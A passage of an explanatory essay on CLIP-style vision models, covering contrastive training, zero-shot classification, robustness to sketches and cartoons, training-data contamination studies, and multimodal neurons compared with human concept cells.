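# Abstraction and brittleness in vision models trained on web images and text

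## How CLIP matches pictures to words

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training, is a vision model that OpenAI released in January 2021. OpenAI trained it on images from the web and the text posted with them. It can sort pictures into categories using only a list of the category names, with no further training. It also handles sketches, cartoons and statues better than earlier systems did. In March 2021 OpenAI suggested that this ability may have a drawback, because a word written in a scene can override the object in it. Whether the ability and the weakness have the same cause is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the model connects pictures with words.

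People recognise a horse whether it is photographed, drawn, painted or carved in wood. Getting a computer to do the same is called the cross-depiction problem. Cai and colleagues (2015), in *The Cross-Depiction Problem*, built two databases to study it and found that no method of the time coped with either naming the object in a picture or locating it. The problem persisted with neural networks. *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations* (2019) reports that, in a network's internal coordinates, pictures of one class in different styles tended to lie further apart than pictures of different classes in one style. A painted horse could therefore be closer to a painted cow than to a photographed horse. The paper attributed the problem mainly to those coordinates, and much less to the learning algorithms built on top of them. CLIP learns its coordinates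 in a different way.

### Training on matched pairs

CLIP learned from 400 million images from the web, each paired with its accompanying text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a training process that takes these pairs in batches of 32,768.

CLIP consists of two neural networks. The vision encoder turns each picture in the batch into an embedding, a list of numbers. The text encoder turns each caption into an embedding with the same number of entries. Each embedding describes an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The program then scales every arrow to length one, so only its direction carries information.

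CLIP then compares every picture with every caption using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their two arrows. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The results form a square table with 32,768 rows for the pictures and 32,768 columns for the captions. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and the other entries, more than a billion of them, each compare a picture with a different picture's caption.

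A contrastive loss grades this table. For each picture it poses a multiple-choice question: which of the 32,768 captions belongs here? Write c(i,j) for the cosine between picture i and caption j, and s for a scale factor that the model learns along the way. The loss for picture i is then

loss(i) = −log [ exp(s·c(i,i)) / Σⱼ exp(s·c(i,j)) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is the probability that the model gives to the true caption. Moving the picture closer to its own caption or farther from the others raises this probability, which lowers the loss. The training process repeats the calculation down the columns, matching each caption to a picture, and averages the two losses. It then adjusts both encoders slightly to reduce that average. Over many batches, this moves true pairs closer together and mismatched pairs farther apart.

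The training procedure doesn't specify which features of a picture should be used to match it to its caption. The model can use the object's shape, the background, the artist's style or a word printed on a sign, as long as it helps single out the right caption. The loss never compares two pictures directly, so they become similar in training only by scoring high against the same text.

OpenAI chose matching partly for efficiency. According to *CLIP*, the announcement that accompanied the release, the company first tried a model that predicted the caption from the image but had trouble scaling it up. In small and medium-sized experiments, contrastive matching was four to ten times more efficient at reaching a given quality of classification. The best CLIP model trained for two weeks on 256 graphics processors.

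Newer models still use CLIP's training method. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, already used the name for both the general technique and OpenAI's own networks, and that usage has stuck. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, call such contrastive models the mainstream approach to understanding the content of images. Their version, from Google DeepMind, is trained on 10 billion images and replaces CLIP's multiple-choice question with a yes-or-no question about whether each picture and caption in the batch belong together. It also adds other training tasks, such as writing captions.

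Many language models that accept images now use encoders like these to process them. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) attached 70 vision encoders to each of three small language models and tested all 210 combinations on eleven benchmarks. Encoders trained with language consistently ranked highest, especially the SigLIP 2 family and MetaCLIP, both descendants of CLIP. Any weakness caused by this training method therefore still matters for current models.

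### Classifying with words alone

An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed set of categories from labelled examples. ImageNet, the standard collection, has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 categories, and a network trained on it can give only those 1,000 answers. CLIP can classify pictures without such examples. The user writes out the possible labels, usually inside a sentence such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into an embedding. The vision encoder does the same for the picture, and CLIP picks the label whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model has seen zero training examples of the task.

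Radford and colleagues report that the best CLIP model correctly labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test photographs by matching them to words, about as many as the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet's labelled training set. The largest SigLIP 2 model reaches 85.0%.

CLIP converts cosines into percentages by multiplying each one by a learned scale and applying the softmax function. As in the loss, softmax exponentiates each scaled cosine and divides it by the total of the exponentials. Training caps the scale at 100, and the released model uses that maximum, according to the instructions that accompany OpenAI's *CLIP* code.

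Suppose a user offers the labels "apple" and "iPod" for a photograph of an apple. (The pair comes from a well-known OpenAI demonstration, in which an apple had a handwritten "iPod" label stuck to it.) If the cosine is 0.30 for "apple" and 0.27 for "iPod", multiplying by 100 gives scores of 30 and 27. Softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, which is 3. The exponential of 3 is about 20, so "apple" is about twenty times as probable as "iPod", or roughly 95% against 5%.

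The 95% probability comes from a small difference between the two cosines, which correspond to angles of about 72.5 and 74.3 degrees, less than two degrees apart. If something in the picture shifts its embedding so that the cosine for "apple" falls by 0.015 and the cosine for "iPod" rises by 0.015, the labels tie. A second shift of the same size gives "iPod" a probability of 95%. A gap of 0.01 between the cosines is enough to split the probabilities 73% to 27%, and a gap of 0.05 gives the leading label more than 99%.

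Gaps this narrow are common. In the sample output that OpenAI provides with the code, the model gives an image's label "a diagram" a probability of 99.3% and "a dog" 0.4%, which corresponds to a difference in cosine of about 0.055. In another sample with 100 labels, "snake" ranks first at 65% and "turtle" second at 12%, which corresponds to a difference of under 0.02.

The percentages also depend on which labels the user supplies, since they must add up to 100 across those labels. They only compare the labels with one another, so a label can score high even when every label on the list is wrong. OpenAI reports that when the list combined racial categories with terms such as "criminal" and "animal", the model put about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 20 or under into the derogatory classes. Adding the label "child" cut the figure to about 8.7% for the same pictures.

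### Three ways to show a thing

The argument over CLIP depends on distinguishing three ways an image can represent its subject. A photograph of an apple is a literal depiction that keeps the skin's fine texture, highlights and colour. A charcoal sketch or plaster model of an apple is an iconic depiction, or rendition, which resembles the fruit in outline or proportion but omits or changes the surface detail. The written word "apple" is a symbolic cue. It looks nothing like an apple and stands for one only because English speakers use it that way.

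The vocabulary goes back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce (1902) calls a thing an icon of another to the extent that it resembles the other and serves as its sign. A symbol gets its meaning from convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs* explains. A photograph is also at least partly an icon by Peirce's definition, so applying "iconic" only to sketches and statues is narrower than his usage.

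The labels describe a relation between an image and a subject, and one image can have several such relations at once. Apple's logo is an iconic depiction of a piece of fruit, but it is also a symbolic cue for a maker of phones and music players, which it does not resemble. A model that answers "iPod" on seeing the logo has learned a real association. Whether the answer is a mistake depends on what the user wanted to know.

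Web captions mostly don't specify whether an image is a photograph, a drawing or a picture of text. A press photograph of an actor in a Spider-Man costume, a panel from the comic and a poster with the title in large letters may all appear online with the caption "Spider-Man". The text encoder gives identical captions identical embeddings, so the vision encoder has to place all three images near the same point to match them well, although they share little in colour, texture or even outline. A system that kept photographs in one region and drawings in another, with no direction common to both, would do worse in training on every such caption.

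Fang and colleagues recovered the original text from the photo-sharing site Flickr for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and checked whether it contained the name of the ImageNet category. The title alone contained the name in 52% of cases, and the title, description and tags together contained it in 94%. The figure for the web at large is probably lower, because ImageNet's makers had found their pictures by searching for those names. The results also cover only photographs, so they aren't direct evidence about cartoons. Still, they fit the idea that the text around an image tends to identify its subject, though sometimes indirectly, as when the owner of a picture of a payphone called it "A Phone Call at Night".

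In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, the research article behind OpenAI's claim, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) expect language models to sort words by topic. They reason that if CLIP has to match pictures with text, either its text side must give up those topics or its vision side must develop visual counterparts to them. They also point out that a caption writer has to recognise the sport in a stadium photograph and know the name of a politician pictured at a microphone. Both arguments suggest that the matching task rewards abstraction.

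The pressure to ignore style is limited because many captions mention the medium ("pencil sketch", "film poster"), and keeping that information helps the model match those captions to their images. Two images of the same subject can therefore still differ in the parts of the embedding that record style.

### OpenAI's claim and its premises

In March 2021 OpenAI reported finding "multimodal neurons" in CLIP, single units that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and images of its written name. OpenAI said these neurons might explain CLIP's accuracy on "surprising visual renditions of concepts". It also warned that their ability to generalise across "the literal and the iconic" might be a weakness as well as a strength.

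The remark is short, and its authors hedged it. Spelled out as an argument, it rests on four premises:

1. CLIP recognises renditions well.
2. It does so through features that several kinds of depiction share, a feature being a pattern of activity in the network that tracks some property of the image.
3. Those same features also respond to words and symbols.
4. A classifier that relies on them cannot tell which kind of cue set them off.

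If all four hold, a misleading word can affect the model as a picture would, because of the same features that let the model recognise a cartoon.

OpenAI cited CLIP's results on test sets that include sketches, cartoons and statues as evidence that the model handles renditions well. As evidence of shared features, it cited a unit that responds to Spider-Man in costume, to illustrations of him and to the word "spider". Another unit, connected with finance, responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$". By activating this unit, the researchers could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

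OpenAI's sentence refers to the literal and the iconic, but the dollar signs are symbols. The wording therefore treats two generalisations as one, from photographs to drawings and from pictures to writing. A network might use the same features for both, in which case nobody could remove its weakness to writing without damaging its ability to recognise drawings. It might instead use separate features, which would have developed in the same model only because both helped it fit the same web data. An engineer could then hope to disable the reading and keep the ability to recognise drawings.

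## How well CLIP recognises sketches, cartoons and statues, and why

OpenAI's argument starts from the premise that CLIP recognises renditions well. Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, two collections that show ImageNet's categories in forms other than ordinary photographs. CLIP scores far higher on both than earlier networks did. The explanation depends on how many drawings and paintings were in CLIP's training data.

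### The test sets

ImageNet's collection rules asked for photographs only, so a network trained on it has seen very few drawings. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) used this gap to build ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions), which they describe in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. It contains 30,000 pictures of 200 ImageNet categories as paintings, cartoons, sculptures, embroidery, toys and so on. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet got 63.9% of them wrong.

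ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 ImageNet categories in one style. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, aiming to match the size of ImageNet's test set, with 50 images per category. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the category name, restricted the results to black and white, and collected 100 images for each category. They then deleted by hand any images that were irrelevant or belonged to a similar category. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so the 50,000 images are not all separate drawings.

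AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, named only 12% of these sketches correctly. Some of its mistakes suggest that it was matching small parts of the picture. For example, it labelled a stethoscope as a hook and an Afghan hound as a mop.

Some drawings appear in both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, so the two scores are not fully independent.

Two other collections help interpret the results. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects against varied backgrounds, rotated and seen from odd viewpoints, and 113 of its categories overlap with ImageNet's. Its images are hard to recognise even though they are photographs, which makes them a useful comparison with drawings. DomainNet contains nearly 600,000 images in six groups: photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and quick doodles. All of these sets test a model under distribution shift, meaning that the test images differ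 in kind from those used to train a standard ImageNet network.

### CLIP's scores

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compares the best CLIP model of 2021 with a ResNet-101, a larger relative of the ResNet-50. The two are equally accurate on ImageNet, so their differences on other datasets are easy to interpret. In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. The table gives the percentage of images each model labelled correctly.

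| Test set | ResNet-101 | Best CLIP model, 2021 | CLIP ViT-B/16, measured in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 66.7 |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs, collected the same way) | 64.3 | 70.1 | 60.9 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | not tested |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fooled a ResNet-50) | 2.7 | 77.1 | 47.9 |

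On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-101 makes more than five times as many mistakes as the best CLIP model. The smaller CLIP model is almost ten percentage points less accurate than the ResNet-101 on ordinary photographs, but it recognises about twice as many renditions.

Both CLIP models score higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, but ImageNet-R has only 200 categories to choose from and ImageNet has 1,000, so the higher scores don't show that cartoons are easier for CLIP than photographs. The ResNet-101's 2.7% on ImageNet-A exaggerates the contrast, because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a closely related network had already misclassified.

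Huang and colleagues compared more than twenty methods of test-time adaptation, which uses the unlabelled test images to adjust a trained model's predictions. The best method on ImageNet-R raised ViT-B/16's accuracy to 79.3%, and a different method raised its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch to 52.1%. The ImageNet-R method moves only the embeddings of the category names, so some of CLIP's errors on renditions come from the positions of those embeddings and can be corrected without changing how the model processes the image.

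In the same measurements, ViT-B/16 averaged 25.5% on photographs damaged by noise, blur, simulated weather and similar effects, well below its score on black-and-white sketches. Both kinds of image lose surface detail, so a model that ignored surface detail should do well on both. The comparison isn't exact, since heavy noise can hide an object's outline and a sketch usually emphasises it, but CLIP seems to handle particular styles better than missing detail in general.

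### Effective robustness

Raw scores on a shifted test set can be misleading, because a more accurate classifier tends to do better on everything. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on shifted ones, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted images but drops 14 points from its ordinary score, compared with 5 for the first.

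To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models. On several sets of new photographs, a model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images predicted its accuracy on the shifted ones closely. They fitted a curve to the standard models and defined effective robustness as the distance above it:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ordinary images and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on shifted ones. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. It comes from converting each accuracy p to its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and fitting a straight line to the results. A standard model has a ρ of about zero.

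The ResNet-101 makes this easy to apply to CLIP. Since it matches the best CLIP model on ImageNet, its score on a shifted set can stand in for β. On ImageNet-R this gives

ρ ≈ 88.9 − 37.7 = 51.2 points,

and on ImageNet-Sketch it gives 60.2 − 25.2 = 35.0 points. These are approximations. A strict calculation would fit the curve through many networks, and for ImageNet-R it would use each model's accuracy on photographs of the same 200 categories. But the gap is much too large to be an artefact of choosing one network. Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues found that most attempts to make models robust had no effect on new photographs, and the gains they report from training on more data were around one or two points.

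Radford and colleagues also adapted CLIP to ImageNet's labelled photographs. They kept the vision encoder fixed and replaced the written labels with a simple classifier fitted to the encoder's embeddings. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet, but fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and 2.8 points on ImageNet-Sketch.

Effective robustness falls further than those losses suggest, because higher ImageNet accuracy also raises the score expected on the shifted sets. The rise from 76.2% to 85.4% is an increase of about 0.60 in log-odds. If the fitted line had a slope of 1, chosen here for illustration, the expected score on ImageNet-R would rise by the same amount in log-odds, from 37.7% to about 52.5%. The retrained classifier scores 88.9 − 4.7 = 84.2%, so its effective robustness would be about 32 points instead of 51. On average across the seven shifted sets that Radford and colleagues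 used, CLIP lost most of its effective robustness in this way.

Fitting the classifier to photographs didn't change the encoder, so every drawing kept its embedding. Only the boundaries between categories moved, and boundaries fitted to photographs suit drawings slightly less well than boundaries taken from words. The loss is small compared with the 84% that the classifier still scores on ImageNet-R. Because the classifier learned its categories from photographs, that score means that the vision encoder already places renditions near photographs of the same thing, and that the written labels are a minor part of why CLIP recognises them.

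### Where the advantage is largest

By 2021, ResNet-101 was no longer a strong baseline. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) compared two more modern network designs, each in a CLIP version and a supervised version trained on labelled images. The supervised versions were first trained on a larger edition of ImageNet with many more categories, and both reached 85.5% accuracy on the standard edition. The CLIP versions, trained on 400 million captioned web images, reached 67.0% and 66.3%.

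The supervised models scored higher than CLIP on most of the robustness tests, including the photographs in ImageNet-A and the damaged photographs in ImageNet-C. CLIP scored higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, even though it scored more than 18 points lower on ordinary photographs.

This comparison shows that better supervised training can make up for CLIP's lead on unusual photographs, while CLIP keeps its lead on renditions. It doesn't hold ordinary accuracy constant, so it can't show that CLIP lacks effective robustness on photographs. CLIP scored 40 points higher on ObjectNet than the equally accurate ResNet-101. Vishniakov and colleagues take CLIP's lead on renditions as a sign that it handles "abstract or creative visuals" better. They also found the CLIP models overconfident on ImageNet-R, meaning that the models gave their answers higher probabilities than their accuracy justified.

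### Ruling out size, captions and the loss

CLIP differed from a standard ImageNet network in several ways, any of which could have produced the extra robustness. It trained on different images, and about 300 times as many. It learned from captions instead of category labels, trained with a contrastive loss, and used written prompts at test time. Fang and colleagues tested these differences in turn.

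The evidence on dataset size comes from earlier experiments in which Taori and colleagues, among others, trained networks on random subsets of a dataset. Smaller subsets lowered accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, so the models moved down the same curve relating the two accuracies, and their effective robustness did not change. Adding more images of the same kind makes a model more accurate, but by this evidence it doesn't lift the model above the curve.

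To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues used the ImageNet photographs whose Flickr text they had recovered. They trained some models to match the photographs with that text, as CLIP does, and others to predict their category labels. Both kinds were close to the same curve, far below OpenAI's CLIP. The best caption-trained model reached only 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet, 10.9% on ImageNet-R and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

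Half a million captions may be too few to learn much about language, so the researchers repeated the experiment with OpenAI's pretrained text encoder, which had learned from 400 million captions. In one version, they trained only a new vision encoder from scratch. Accuracy improved, but effective robustness again did not.

Fang and colleagues then turned to a dataset that does produce robust CLIP models, YFCC-15M, which contains nearly 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. They first trained a network on the images alone using SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to match two altered copies of the same picture. Next they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories and kept the images whose captions contained exactly one. That left 1.69 million images, about 11% of the set, which they used to train an ordinary classifier on top of the image-only network.

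Without using any language model, the resulting model came close to CLIP's accuracy. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet, compared with 37.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. On the shifted sets, it averaged 18.8%, compared with CLIP's 19.9%. Its effective robustness was about the same as CLIP's.

The remaining two explanations, prompt choice and the contrastive loss, were easier to dismiss. Over a hundred combinations of prompt wording and category names changed CLIP's accuracy, sometimes a lot, but raised its effective robustness no more than mixing in random guesses would have. Three image-only contrastive methods trained on ImageNet showed little or no effective robustness.

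The remaining explanation was the training distribution, meaning the choice of images. Fang and colleagues concluded that captions help indirectly, by letting researchers train on very varied images without having to label them consistently.

Their experiments don't rule out that captions may help by connecting drawings with photographs under the same name. The ImageNet experiment could not have detected this effect, because a dataset made up almost entirely of photographs has almost no drawings to connect. In the YFCC experiment, the category labels came from the captions, so any drawing and photograph whose captions both contained the word "church" would have received the same label. The result shows that a robust vision model doesn't need a language model, but leaves open whether it needs the shared names.

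### Drawings in the training data

Fang and colleagues did not identify which property of CLIP's training images made the model robust. The photographs might have been so varied that the encoder learned to handle any kind of image, including drawings, or the training set might have contained many drawings.

Hendrycks and colleagues had already raised this doubt in 2020 about models trained on a billion Instagram pictures. The images in ImageNet-R are a new kind for a network trained only on ImageNet, but people post plenty of art on Instagram. The web as a whole also contains plenty of art.

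Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested the idea directly in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). Five of the seven had first tried in 2023 by removing from a large training set the images most similar to those in the standard test sets, including exact and near duplicates. CLIP models trained on the remaining images still did well, which at the time looked like good evidence that CLIP generalises to new kinds of image.

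The later paper argues that the earlier one removed too few images from the training set. Deleting near copies of the test sketches leaves all the other sketches in place, and a model can learn the style from those. The presence of such images is called domain contamination. The researchers later counted the renditions still in the filtered training set and found that they made up at least 6.4% of its 187 million images, or more than 11 million pictures.

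To remove renditions altogether, the researchers needed a program that could recognise them. They began with LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and reduced it to about 200 million by removing near-duplicates. One researcher then labelled 19,000 of these images by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. Images that kept fine texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture counted as renditions. Mixtures, edge cases and images consisting mainly of text were labelled ambiguous. Two more annotators checked 3,000 of the labels, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time.

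They used these labels to train several classifiers built on an existing CLIP model, then chose the best one for detecting natural images and the best one for detecting renditions. They set both so that 98% of the images each one accepted from a validation set were correct. This strictness meant that the first classifier found only 41% of the natural images in that set, and the second found only 35% of the renditions.

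Running the classifiers on the 200 million images produced two new datasets, LAION-Natural with about 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with about 16 million. Renditions made up at least 7.9% of the collection under the cautious setting. Under a more balanced setting, they made up 13.9%, compared with 1.2% of ImageNet's training set.

The labels also showed that the test sets mixed natural images and renditions. Of 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, 859 were clear renditions, 22 were natural images and the rest were ambiguous. About a tenth of the images in DomainNet's painting group were natural, and about a ninth of those in its photograph group were renditions. A model that recognises only photographs can score points on a rendition test from the photographs in it, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues also made cleaned versions of the tests.

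### What a model learns from photographs alone

They then trained CLIP models from scratch, each on a different selection of 57 million images. One selection contained only images from LAION-Natural, others had some of the natural images replaced with renditions, and the last was a random sample of the original collection. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests, in percent.

| Training images | Tests of natural images | Tests of renditions |
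|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 38.97 | 40.78 |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.58 | 42.07 |
| 57 million at random | 36.99 | 39.58 |

Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The random sample did nearly as well on renditions, although by the two estimates above it contained only about 4.5 to 8 million clear ones. It also contained many ambiguous images, which may have helped. Either way, a model doesn't seem to need a very large share of renditions in its training data to get most of the benefit.

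Cleaning the tests changed the score most for the model trained without renditions. It scored 21.98% on the original tests, about four points more than on the cleaned ones, while the model whose training data included 13 million renditions scored almost the same on both.

The pattern held for smaller training sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained pairs of models on 4, 16, 30, 45 and 57 million images, with one model in each pair trained only on natural images and the other on a random sample. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, the natural-image model's accuracy was around 0.4 times the other model's at every size. On tests of natural images, the ratio was about 1 or slightly higher.

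The effective robustness results make Fang and colleagues' conclusion more specific. On shifted photographs such as those in ObjectNet, a CLIP model trained only on natural images was as far above the ImageNet curve as one trained on the full collection, so varied photographs are enough for that kind of robustness. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, however, the model trained on natural images had by far the lowest effective robustness of the CLIP models. CLIP's large advantage on renditions therefore depends on having them in the training data.

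From this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues draw the strong conclusion that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains, and that the old problem of generalising from photographs to drawings remains unsolved.

### Abstraction or exposure

Their experiment rules out the most generous explanation of CLIP's scores, that the model learned only from photographs and generalised to drawings. CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R can't be taken as a measure of how well it handles unfamiliar styles, because it had probably seen those styles in training. Researchers still use the two datasets to test CLIP under distribution shift, for example in the comparison by Huang and colleagues.

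When OpenAI announced CLIP, it said that the model still generalised poorly to images that its training data did not cover. For example, CLIP correctly read 88% of a standard set of handwritten digits, while people read 99.75%. A handwritten 7 is a much simpler image than a cartoon of a dog, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the result.

Still, something CLIP learned from photographs carries over to drawings, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that it learned the two as unrelated subjects. A score of 17.81% is low, but random guessing on tests with hundreds of categories would give less than 1%.

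It is hard to measure exactly how much CLIP transfers from photographs to renditions, because LAION-Natural is not perfectly clean. Even a 1% error rate would leave 570,000 pictures in it that aren't clear photographs. The labelling rules also counted some images containing simple drawings as natural, such as photographs of street signs with a walking figure or of objects with a common logo. Both kinds of image would help a supposedly photograph-only model on rendition tests, so the true transfer may be somewhat smaller than the score suggests.

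The better evidence for transfer comes from a second experiment, in which Mayilvahanan and colleagues fixed the number of natural images and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests, so the two kinds of image must have something in common inside the model. Adding renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images. But a few renditions improved recognition of renditions more than a much larger number of natural images did.

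They also looked for the best mixture of renditions and natural images at a fixed total size. In the text of the paper, they recommend between one rendition for every three natural images and equal numbers of each. The chart's caption gives the reverse, between equal numbers and three renditions for every natural image. Most likely, the caption has the ratio in the wrong order. An even split falls within the best range in both versions.

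These results fit a middle position, in which CLIP needs to see drawings before it can recognise them well but learns them partly in terms of what it already knows from photographs. Captions shared by drawings and photographs could link the two. On this account, the abstraction is real, and CLIP learns it from examples of each style. It would still be a useful ability. A person who had never seen a drawing might also need a few examples, and that would not show that they had learned drawn dogs and real dogs as separate subjects.

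The result may not apply to OpenAI's model. The experiment's largest training set had 57 million images, compared with 400 million for OpenAI's, and the models tested were small and scored only about 40% on natural images. OpenAI has not released its training data, so outside researchers can't count the drawings in it or retrain the model without them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that their findings should hold at larger scales, since the ratio of 0.4 barely changed as the data grew fourteenfold. They also cite Fang and colleagues' evidence that robustness depends little on the training method. But they cite a 2024 study suggesting that rich captions make some contribution of their own.

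The experiment is less informative about statues than about drawings and paintings. A photograph of a marble horse has plenty of fine texture, but the texture is that of marble, not of a horse. Sorting images by whether they keep fine texture may therefore leave many such photographs among the natural images, and labellers were told to put sculptures surrounded by real objects in the ambiguous group. ImageNet-R combines drawings, paintings and statues into one score, so we can't use that score to determine how CLIP comes to recognise a statue.

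The first premise of OpenAI's argument, that CLIP recognises renditions well, therefore holds only for styles that its training data covered. The second premise is that CLIP does this through features it also uses for photographs. The finding that photographs reduce the number of drawings a model needs gives this some support, but accuracy scores can't confirm it, because a model could reach the same label through two separate sets of features. Settling the question requires examining the units inside the network.

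## Units that respond to photographs, drawings and written names alike

Goh and colleagues found multimodal neurons in CLIP and compared them to cells that neuroscientists had recorded in the human brain sixteen years earlier. OpenAI cites these neurons as evidence that the model uses shared features for photographs and drawings.

### Concept cells in the human brain

Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, to find the source of their seizures. In a first session, each patient looked at about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures neurons responded to, then showed three to eight different pictures of each person, landmark, animal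 or object in them. In most sessions they also showed the written names.

One unit responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the letters "Halle Berry" on the screen. It responded to Berry dressed as Catwoman but not to other pictures of Catwoman. The images it responded to have almost no colours or outlines in common. Another unit responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had mistaken the temple for the Opera House, so the response matched what the patient thought the pictures showed.

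Such units were rare. Of the 993 the researchers recorded, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to varied pictures of the same subject. Only eight responded to a person and to that person's written name. Many of the 993 were "multi-units", combined signals from several neurons, which the equipment couldn't separate.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues warned against concluding that the brain has one cell per person. Some units responded to two different people. Also, if each cell responded to only one subject, researchers would be very unlikely to find that subject by showing a patient fewer than a hundred pictures. Each cell therefore probably responds to other things the patient wasn't shown.

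Later recordings found a larger share of cells that respond to names. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, of which 86 also responded to the matching written name. The paper calls only those 86 "concept cells". Even the best-known cells respond to associated people or things. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to a picture of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

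Researchers also disagree about what the human neurons encode. The classic view is that they represent a person's identity regardless of visual features, but Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala* that the neurons encode identity through the features of the face.

### The units in CLIP

Goh and colleagues studied the last convolutional layer of the vision encoder in four CLIP models, mainly one called RN50x4, an enlarged ResNet-50. Each unit in this layer produces a number, its activation, which rises when the picture contains the pattern that the unit detects. They used three methods to work out what each pattern was:

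- They searched a large image collection for the pictures that activated the unit most.
- They used feature visualisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise the unit's activation until a recognisable pattern appears.
- They rendered English words as images and ranked the words by how strongly they activated the unit. These words reached the vision encoder as pixels and never passed through the text encoder.

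The Spider-Man unit is number 244 in RN50x4. It responds to the character, the word "spider", photographs of spiders and spider-themed icons. For comparison, Goh and colleagues looked at a unit in Inception v1, an older network trained on ImageNet. That unit detects faces in photographs but hardly responds to drawings of faces or to text.

To estimate how many units had a clear meaning, the researchers checked a sample of 50. They could interpret 76% of them (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and 6% made no sense to them. An interpretable unit need not respond to photographs, drawings and writing alike, so the 76% isn't an estimate of how common multimodal neurons are. Some interpretable units respond to an image's style, such as how someone drew or photographed it. Information about style is also still present at the end of the encoder.

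The researchers most carefully measured a unit for Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a unit in every CLIP model they examined. Because the images that activate a unit most show only the extreme of its behaviour, the researchers divided the unit's whole range of activation into equal steps, collected about 650 images across those steps, and labelled each by hand without seeing how strongly it activated the unit. Above 30 standard deviations from zero, more than 90% of the images related to Trump. The unit responds to caricatures, effigies and campaign hats as well as photographs, and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence.

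Images connected with black and gay rights pushed the activation well below zero. The labelled set contained only four such images, so the researchers also tested ten top image-search results for each topic and found the same effect.

The 90% figure means that nearly all very strong responses come from Trump-related images, but it doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump produce a strong response. To investigate this, the researchers searched for photographs of various public figures speaking at a microphone and compared the activations. Responses were generally stronger for figures whom people associate more closely with Trump.

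### Why captions might produce them

Goh and colleagues say the units form because the vision encoder has to match topics in captions. CLIP's developers gave them a version that learned to predict text instead of matching it. Its units looked similar, which fits this account and suggests that the contrastive loss isn't essential.

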